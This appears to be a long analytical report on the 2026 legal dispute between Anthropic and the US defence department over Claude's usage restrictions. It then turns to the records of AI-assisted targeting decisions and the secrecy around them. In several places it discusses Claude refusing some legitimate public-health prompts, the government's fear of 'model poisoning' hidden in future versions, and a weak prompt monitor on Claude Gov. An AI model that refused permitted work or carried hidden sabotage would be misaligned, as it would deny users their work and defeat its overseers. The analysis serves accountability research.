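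### Five ways to enforce a policy

The simplest way to apply a usage policy on a classified network is to write it into the contract. To enforce the contract, the company then has to discover a breach and persuade the customer or a court to act. Anthropic's policy for the Department's work was already looser than its commercial one. In January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Department used the model.

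Intermediaries make a contract harder to enforce. The Department obtained Claude Gov through partner platforms, and the partners rather than the Department agreed to the usage policy. One partner was Palantir, the data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System ran on Claude and other models. An officer who used Maven for a prohibited purpose would have made no promise to Anthropic. Anthropic would probably have had to complain to Palantir, which would have had little reason to offend its customer.

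A company can also train the model to refuse certain requests. This training happens before delivery, so the refusals remain part of the model on a classified network, and the company does not need to see how the model is used there. But the model can respond only to the text it receives. If targeting software sends it intelligence reports about a building to summarise, the request may not show whether a person or a machine will act on the summary. Trained refusals therefore work much better for requests that are recognisable from their text, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe, than for a rule about how the model's output is used.

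A model's refusals can also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence, but the government repeatedly brought up the episode in court.

To monitor whether customers follow its usage policy, a company has to see their prompts, or at least warnings derived from them. On the commercial service, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity it considers harmful as it happens, and they sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, so it could not examine any evidence of misuse that might exist on the network.

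A company that controlled hosting and updates could change or withdraw its model after delivery. According to the undisputed evidence before Lin, a Claude model on the Department's systems is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one to replace it entirely. Cloud providers and the Department then test the new model on prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Department decides whether to install it. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests, but it responds to feedback and requests.

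A company's last resort is to stop supplying the customer. If the company hosts the model itself, it can do this by closing the account. If the model is already on the customer's network, ending the agreement takes away the legal right to use it, but the model keeps working until the customer removes it. The government may also be able to stop a supplier from leaving. In February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and the company did not threaten to leave in the middle of an operation.

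On the Department's network, Anthropic could influence a model's behaviour only until it delivered the model. After that, it could decline to deliver the next one, but it depended on the Department's word about how the current one was used. This arrangement is sensible for security, since no defence ministry wants an outsider reading its prompts. However, it meant that Anthropic could not check whether the Department followed the rule it had written, because it had no access to the records.

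### From the July 2025 contract to the designation

The restrictions had caused no trouble for a long time before the dispute. The Department's counterintelligence agency had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into use across the Department. Both restrictions were in force throughout, and Lin found no document from before March 2026 in which the Department had identified a supply chain risk.

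That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's generative AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", one of several wordings of the all-lawful-purposes standard. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises a later court filing by the company, dates the demand to September 2025. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" provision in every Department contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now resisting a general rule.

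Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to run a weapon without a person, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law. For example, a model could build a profile of everyone in a legally obtained set of location records, while an analyst can follow only a few of them. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Department's conduct of operations.

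Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the Department. According to his later declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, Michael had a practical point, because phoning a company is a poor way for a commander to get an exception during an attack.

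In February Axios reported that the Department had used Claude in the American intervention in Venezuela. The court record contains a related complaint that an Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, had talked to a software vendor that supports the Department and questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The order does not identify the operation or specify whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's competence. Nobody at Anthropic acted to stop the use, and before the designation Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it.

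Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act, if it refused. Lin later remarked that these threats contradicted each other, because the first treats a company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

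Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and others. Hegseth then posted a directive to make the designation, adding that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Michael finished the supporting analysis, a four-page memo, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

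The reasons Michael's memo gave for the designation included the restrictive terms, the supposed approval role, Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its leaders' questioning of a use of Claude. The last reason matters for accountability in general because a single question from a supplier, with no action behind it, helped to justify excluding that supplier. The Department could reply that a company that questions one operation may obstruct the next, but other suppliers are still likely to conclude that it is safer not to ask.

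### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, filing both cases on 9 March 2026. Much of the confusion about who won comes from treating the two designations as one.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision for the Department that Congress enacted after concern in 2010 about attacks through suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
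| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a covered product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

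Lin had suspended the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She wrote that Congress had aimed § 3252 at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that arguing openly about contract terms is not such an act. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for protected speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

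Lin also found faults in the Department's own review. The statute required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not do so. Departmental regulations required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael instead. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments after a reorganisation, but nobody had amended the regulation. Michael was also negotiating the contract at the time, which made his assessment a weak check, whatever it concluded.

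In April the appeal judges in Washington refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtains AI during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The majority's reading depended on the word "manipulate". According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the statute does not require a bad motive.

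ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected both constitutional claims, finding that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, and that it had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

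Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats like sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her description of a future contractor's choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Under the majority's reading, it is hard to see what limits the statute. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse something, so every developer manipulates its product in the majority's sense, and only the Secretary's judgement about national security determines which ones are acceptable.

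The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case. This is easy to accept on the wording of the two statutes, since one requires an adversary and the other only a person, but harder to accept on motive. Both courts considered the same few days in late February and early March, yet Lin found retaliation for speech while the majority found a disagreement over a contract.

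The September ruling lets the Department keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Department work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. BBC News reported in early October that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's products, including inside Maven.

The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would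 probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, when Lin ruled in August, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold by agreement until the decision in Washington.

### How the courts treated Anthropic's control over Claude

The government changed its account of the danger as the California case went on. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. After the company explained how the model runs on the Department's systems, he dropped that claim in his declaration of 24 March and discussed only updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would hide something harmful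 in a future version.

Lin treated the change as a sign of pretext and also rejected the new theory on its merits. The Department tests each model before installing it and controls when any new version goes into service, and it had offered no evidence that the tests would miss a hidden defect. The government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only the Department's lack of trust still distinguished Anthropic, and Lin did not think public criticism could justify treating a supplier as a potential saboteur.

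The D.C. Circuit majority considered an earlier stage, when Anthropic trains the model. It noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

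The two accounts of the technology are partly compatible, because a company can shape a model's behaviour before delivery even if it cannot alter the model afterwards. The courts disagree about how the contract relates to the training. Lin described the two restrictions for the Department as purely contractual, while the majority believed that Anthropic could and would train the model to refuse requests that violated them. The known refusals are weak evidence for the majority's view. The incident that Lin examined involved a health agency using the commercial model, and it concerned neither weapons nor surveillance. But the majority did not need proof that Anthropic had trained either restriction into Claude Gov, because it asked only whether the Department's fear was reasonable, and Anthropic is able to train such restrictions into a model.

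Testing would reduce that fear but not remove it. An open refusal is much easier to find than hidden sabotage, because testers can give the model the tasks that troops will give it and see whether it declines. But they cannot test every situation, and a refusal in an unforeseen emergency could lead to deaths. This risk is a good reason for the Department to demand documentation of what a supplier has trained its model to refuse, but a weaker reason to exclude one supplier, since a rival's model might also refuse in an untested situation.

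### What Amodei said about the Minab strike

In June 2026 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in American targeting systems, and in particular about the strike on the school in Minab. He said that Anthropic did not know whether the Department had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that if it had, the use would not have breached the company's restrictions.

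The first half of his answer fits the evidence in court. A company that cannot read prompts or risk scores cannot find out on its own whether its model helped select a particular target. It could ask the Department or Palantir, but neither has to reply, and the company could not check a reply against the record. When reporters ask a supplier about a strike, "we do not know" may be an honest answer, but it gives them no new information.

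Even if Anthropic could see everything, it would have found that the officer in the invented strike complied with its policy. The company's restriction concerned fully autonomous weapons, so it did not apply to a decision-support system, however little attention the person approving the strike gave it. The policy had no minimum review time, no rule about the age of images and no limit on civilian deaths, and Anthropic had never claimed that it did.

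Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. With better monitoring, a company would learn more about uses that its policy allows. A broader policy requiring a documented human check of every recommended target would cover the hypothetical strike, but without access to the record, the company could not tell whether anyone was following the policy. Public debate in early 2026 centred on whether the Department would accept the two restrictions, but neither would have much affected the AI-assisted targeting that the Department was reportedly already doing on a large scale.

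### OpenAI, Google and Project Nimbus

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the action against Anthropic and, unusually, published some of the wording. The contract allows the Department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human decision for each shot, so the clause seems to forbid little that the directive allows. OpenAI maintained that the contract ties the Department to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if the government later relaxes them. This would be a real protection if a court read the contract the same way. After criticism, the company announced additional wording against the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

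OpenAI put more weight on its technical safeguards. It would run the models in the cloud rather than install them on weapons or other equipment in the field, keep control of its own safety software, and keep some employees with security clearances involved. If these arrangements work as OpenAI described them, the company has kept some of the monitoring and hosting powers that Anthropic lacked. Cleared employees might notice a breach, but they could not tell the public about it, and they would have to report a major customer to an employer that wants to keep the contract. Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. His opinion needs some discounting because he was writing about a rival that had just replaced Anthropic. OpenAI's description of its own contract also needs some discounting, since outsiders have only the extracts that the company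 chose to publish.

In April 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had also agreed to let the Department use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The reported text states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If the report is accurate, Google's agreement names the same two dangers that Anthropic named but leaves Google almost no means of acting on them. The statement of what the models are "intended" for is closer to a principle than to a restriction, though it may influence how officials behave and gives critics something to quote.

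The reported terms of Project Nimbus go further still, because they prevent the suppliers from cutting off service. Under this 2021 contract, worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, partly from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access even if its use breaks their terms of service. The ministry had reportedly foreseen that employees, shareholders or campaigners might press the companies to withdraw. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

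Microsoft, which is not a party to Nimbus, cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 after press reports about surveillance. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google or Amazon would not be free to do the same, even if it investigated a similar allegation and found it true. The clause is prudent for Israel, since no state wants a foreign company to be able to cut off its government's computing services. It also means that the companies' published policies can mislead readers who assume those policies apply to every customer.

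### Who should set the limits

According to Lin's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Department holds that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the constitutional argument in April, writing that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company". The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that in a republic "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

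There are good reasons for the government, rather than its suppliers, to decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A commander who relies on several models cannot work with a different set of prohibitions for each. Suppliers that are allowed to set limits may also set bad ones. People who like Anthropic's two restrictions might object if a supplier whose owner disapproved of a particular ally trained its model not to help defend that country.

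The argument is weaker where it assumes that the law already contains the limits. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Department itself wrote and is now revising. Government lawyers usually make the first decision about what surveillance is lawful, often in secret, and the people being watched seldom learn enough to challenge it. In these areas "all lawful purposes" leaves the choice mostly to the executive branch, which is only one part of an elected government. The case for state control would be much stronger if Congress had debated and enacted the limits, as the committees working on the defence bill have begun to do for autonomous weapons.

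Supporters of supplier limits can point out that the company that trained a model knows more than its customers about how the model fails. A warning that the model cannot safely run a weapon resembles an aircraft maker's limit on speed or load, which nobody would call an attempt to command the air force. The comparison works well for Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons, which the company based on reliability and which better models might make unnecessary. It works less well for surveillance, where Claude might be all too capable. In restricting surveillance, Anthropic was making a political judgement that the law had fallen behind, so the objection that nobody elected the company has more force. Many people will share that judgement, and they may prefer an unelected check to none, but it is still for a legislature to make.

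Supplier limits are also easy to avoid in practice. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors, and the Department soon signed with one. Anthropic itself gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Limits that disappear when the customer changes supplier, or when the supplier needs the sale, can delay a use of AI and draw attention to it, but they can hardly prevent it for long.

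Both courts left the Department free to choose its suppliers. Lin wrote that it could stop using Claude and move to another company by ordinary lawful means, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The remaining dispute is over whether the government may also label the seller a security risk. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the decision stands, suppliers with large defence businesses will probably ask for fewer limits, and the public will hear about fewer disagreements.

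That would be a loss, because the dispute made public information that no usage policy contains. The government filed the whole administrative record on the public docket, officials had to defend their reasons before judges, and Anthropic had to explain under oath what it could and could not see. The courts served as real accountability forums for the decision to exclude a supplier. But neither court had to decide what Claude had contributed to any particular strike, and the public record of the two cases does not show this.

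## The record of a targeting decision and why outsiders cannot see it

An examiner needs the decision record, the stored evidence of a single decision, to find out what Claude or any other model contributed to a strike. Software can keep this record in great detail, but in practice it may be incomplete, lost or secret, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

### What a usable record contains

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how a targeting team might use such software. When analysts ask for targets, it merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area, and the software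 proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians.

By then the system has produced a target list and two sets of strike options. If the log keeps only the second set, nobody can later find out that a less destructive option was on the screen a few minutes earlier.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that military systems log the choice of model, its version, the prompts, the rules triggered, human interventions and the outcome. The design is conceptual and covers the software more fully than the person using it. For a case like the invented strike, a usable record would need at least the following.

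| What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Source data, with the date of each item | Was the information correct, and was it still current? |
| Model, version and settings | Which software made the recommendation, and had anyone tested that version? |
| Prompt or query | What did the operator ask for, and did the wording steer the answer? |
| Output, with the confidence displayed | What did the operator see, and how certain did it look? |
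| Alternatives displayed | Was there a less harmful option, or a sign that the building was civilian? |
| Items the operator opened, and for how long | Did the operator look at the evidence behind the recommendation? |
| Changes to the target, weapon or timing | Did human judgement alter anything? |
| Legal advice and collateral-damage estimate | How many civilian deaths did planners expect, and did a lawyer think the strike lawful? |
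| Approval, with name, time and authority | Who decided, and did that person have the power to? |
| Result, including later casualty reports | What did the strike do, and how far off was the estimate? |

The age of the source data may matter more than anything about the model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that the investigation into the Minab school strike identified two main failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange information. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster and left fewer chances to check it, but did not necessarily create the error. An examiner who has only the software's output might blame the model, or the officer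 who trusted it, for an error that had been in a database for years.

The record has to identify the exact version of the model used, because each retrained version can behave differently. Generative models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the system has to save the answer as well as the inputs.

### What an approval click proves

Suppose the log of the hypothetical strike contains an officer's user number, the target's number, the word "approved" and the time, 14:07:52. The careful officer, who compared the recommendation with that morning's drone video and asked a lawyer, would have left the same entry as the officer with eighty recommendations to clear. The entry shows only that someone using that account pressed the button at that time.

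More detailed logging helps, but it is much better at disproving a review than at proving one. If the officer never opened the picture of the building, she cannot have checked its date on that system. If she had it open for forty seconds, she may have studied it hard or been on the telephone. She may also have examined the building the day before on a different system. Patterns across many decisions help more. An examiner would have good reason to doubt an officer who approved all eighty recommendations at even intervals, including several that newer pictures contradicted.

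Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who did similar work with Lavender, software that identified potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas. The source said they spent about 20 seconds on each target and "had zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A complete and accurate log of that work would contain dozens of valid approvals a day.

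Measuring review time also changes how officers behave. If they know that reviews of under a minute attract questions, they can wait out the minute. A short written reason that mentions something specific to the building would be better evidence, but it would lose its value if officers started pasting in a standard sentence. Someone still has to ask the officer what she saw and why it convinced her, and use the record to check her answer.

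Witnesses at the hearing of 16 September 2026 questioned whether human approval ensures control. Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, discussed auditing decisions after the fact, according to Oliverio. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, and none from the Department of Defense. Commission members could learn what an audit would need, but they had no record to audit.

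### Five ways a record can be unavailable

**Nobody made a record.** This may be true of the American strikes in Iraq in 2024, for which the Department could not say whether it had used AI. One of them, in February, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that computer vision had helped to find the targets for that night's strikes, more than 85 in all. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. In 2026 Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used at any point in the targeting, then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer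 had meant.

Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's casualty assessments, reports that they have not examined the technology behind the choice of target. Quite possibly nobody ever recorded the answer, although the spokesperson's words would also fit a lost record or a poor search. If nobody wrote it down, no later disclosure can supply it. The remedy is to require the entry beforehand, which does not look technically hard. The US agency that analyses satellite imagery already puts a standard label on intelligence products made with AI, and the label would only have to follow the product into the strike file.

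Outsiders may be unable to see the record of a targeting decision because nobody kept it. A system may overwrite old images to save space, or a unit may wipe its computers before going home. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports US National Archives guidance that agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on it to make decisions. Retention rules help only if someone checks that units follow them, and tamper-evident logs can make later deletions visible.

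When the record is classified, some people can still read it. Officials can declassify all or part of it, or let a cleared examiner see it.

**A contractor holds it as a trade secret.** The supplier may treat its training data, test results or safety filters as commercial property. A military that sees only the supplier's documentation may then be unable to reconstruct why a model suppressed or altered an answer, a problem Wei and Shu call "audit asymmetry". In the Anthropic dispute, the Department had the prompts and the company knew how it had trained the model. An examiner would need both, and access is easiest to secure before anyone signs the contract.

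**Nobody can interpret it.** A cleared examiner might have the complete file, including the model's millions or billions of internal numbers, and still not know why the model labelled the building a command post. Researchers sometimes try to explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that imitates it, but Marijan cites scholars who call much of what such methods offer an "ersatz understanding". Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to preserve readable, faithful traces of their reasoning. Faithfulness matters because a language model can produce a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer.

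Officials could give a reply such as "we cannot discuss operational details" in any of the five situations, so relatives may spend years fighting to declassify a file that does not exist.

### American rules on disclosure

Under the Freedom of Information Act, any person, including a foreigner, can ask a US agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then it must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. It does not have to create a record it does not already have.

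For a targeting file the most important exemptions are these:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information about defence and foreign policy, such as the drone video.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as the names of personnel in certain units.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as a supplier's test data. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this easier to claim by ruling that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.
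- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation and legal advice, such as the military lawyer's memo.

An agency could therefore find an exemption for almost every row of the table above. A requester can sue, and a judge may read the documents in private, but judges generally defer to officials' predictions of harm to national security. The 2009 executive order on classification forbids classifying information to conceal illegality or prevent embarrassment, but in practice the officials who classify a file are the first to decide whether they have obeyed that rule.

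Sometimes an agency will neither confirm nor deny that it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Courts accept the response when saying whether a record exists would reveal information that is exempt from disclosure. For example, if an agency admitted to holding a file on the surveillance of a particular man, he would learn that it was watching him. The response is harder to justify for a strike that the military has already announced.

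In a lawsuit, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence. The head of a department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and the judge must decide whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If the claim succeeds, the court excludes the evidence no matter how much the other side needs it, and dismisses the case if it cannot continue without that evidence.

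The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. It became public decades later and described poor maintenance, and critics found nothing in it about the secret equipment on board. Later courts declined to find that the Air Force had deceived the justices, but the case shows how little a successful secrecy claim reveals about a document's contents. A judge who accepts such a claim has decided only that disclosure might do harm, not whether anyone acted properly.

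### The double black box

Ashley Deeks uses the phrase "double black box" for opaque software inside a secret institution. Outsiders cannot see into the national security agencies, whose own staff cannot fully see how the software works. *Losing public law values*, a passage from her 2025 book published by the Miller Center, argues that this combination weakens the secrecy surrogates. Government lawyers have more trouble advising on an operation when they cannot tell what an algorithm weighed or what data a contractor trained it on. Congressional committees with access to secret programmes have long struggled to understand complex technology. Power moves towards engineers, who may know little law but build values into a system when they choose what it should prioritise.

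Deeks expects "double unaccountability". Secrecy already makes it hard to learn which agency carried out a strike, and AI worsens the problem of many hands by adding developers and trainers. Some of them work for contractors. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors, as Deeks notes, but it can cover records that a contractor stores for an agency.

Deeks cites a precedent for the difficulty that lawyers face. The office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises such surveillance, even though no AI was involved. The example shows that secrecy and technical confusion can mislead a court even when officials do not intend to deceive it. Deeks predicts that such errors will become common with neural networks.

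Human judgement is opaque too. Nobody can inspect an officer's mind, and her memory of why she approved the building as a target may change after she learns who died. Software can be easier to examine. If the military has kept the model and its inputs, an examiner can run the software again with a newer picture and see whether the label changes, which is impossible with a person. This makes a good record even more important, because the examiner needs the right version of the software and the right data, as well as access to the secret institution that holds them.

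### Shallow and deep secrets

Secrets also differ in whether outsiders know they exist. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the American legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret shallow when people know the government is withholding something and can roughly guess what kind of thing it is. A secret is deep when a small group of officials hides even its existence, so nobody else can ask about it. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

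A published policy can turn a deep secret, which outsiders don't know exists, into a shallow one, which they know is being kept from them. Because Directive 3000.09 describes a senior review of autonomous weapons, a senator or a journalist can ask how many reviews there have been. Official statements can have the same effect. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), the American commander in the Iran war confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", and Senate Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had helped to select the school in Minab. Futurism reported that the Pentagon would not confirm or deny it.

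Public acknowledgement can also have legal effects. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had records about drone strikes, because senior officials, including the president, had already discussed such strikes in public. The agency then admitted to having records, but the courts let it withhold nearly all of them.

A policy is more useful to outsiders when it is specific. For example, a rule might require units to record the date of every image used to select a target and to keep that record for ten years. An outsider could then request the record, and if the ministry replied that it had none, it would be admitting that it broke its own rule. A promise to use AI responsibly does not identify any file to request. Readers may mistake a general word such as "traceable" for a specific requirement.

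### The New York Times files

In December 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan published *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* in The New York Times. It drew on more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The newspaper began requesting the assessments under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2017 and had to sue to get them.

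The assessments described drone operators and analysts misidentifying people, often because they saw what they expected to see. In Ramadi in 2015, forces bombed a building after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. A review later concluded that the object was a child. In Tokhar, Syria, in 2016, the military thought it had killed 85 fighters, but Khan found that more than 120 villagers had died. The military attributed only about 4 percent of its confirmed cases to misidentification. At the places the newspaper visited, misidentification accounted for 17 percent of incidents and nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

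None of the records the newspaper received contained a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and fewer than a dozen condolence payments followed. This does not prove that anyone deserved punishment. The assessors mainly judged whether a report of casualties was credible, and a separate inquiry would normally have dealt with fault. But they had rarely gathered enough evidence to judge fault. They visited the site in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. Airwars describes a brief, declassified assessment of a 2017 strike in Mosul that killed at least 15 civilians. The assessment includes a newspaper interview with a survivor and does not recommend a fuller investigation.

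The files are strong evidence that written records can reveal a pattern that individual denials conceal. But the process is slow. Khan's article appeared six years after the child died in Ramadi.

### The missing footage from Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The strike set off a large store of explosives that intelligence services had missed, and at least 70 civilians died. The Dutch commander suspected civilian deaths but, without visible proof, left them out of the report that prosecutors use to decide whether to investigate. According to NL Times, the Dutch role was secret, even from parliament, until the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed it in 2019.

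The government appointed a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. In an addendum to its report, the commission describes its search for video that a Dutch F-16 had taken the morning after the strike (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026). The commission first asked for all images in January 2021. That June, military staff told it that the flight had never happened. In October the ministry listed the material as present and classified. In November 2022 the ministry wrote that staff had judged the video not worth keeping and had overwritten it. A USB stick that was supposed to contain the mission archive held only unreadable strings of digits, and the DVD that replaced it contained fire instructions and supply orders.

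The commission published its report in January 2025 without the video. In March the newspaper *de Volkskrant* quoted a senior defence official who did not believe that anyone had destroyed it. Three days later the minister announced that the video had been found. It was on a system at Leeuwarden Air Base, according to NL Times. The commission later discovered that a ministry team had collected a copy in September 2024 and delivered it to the defence archive that November. The commission was still at work then, but nobody had told it about the copy.

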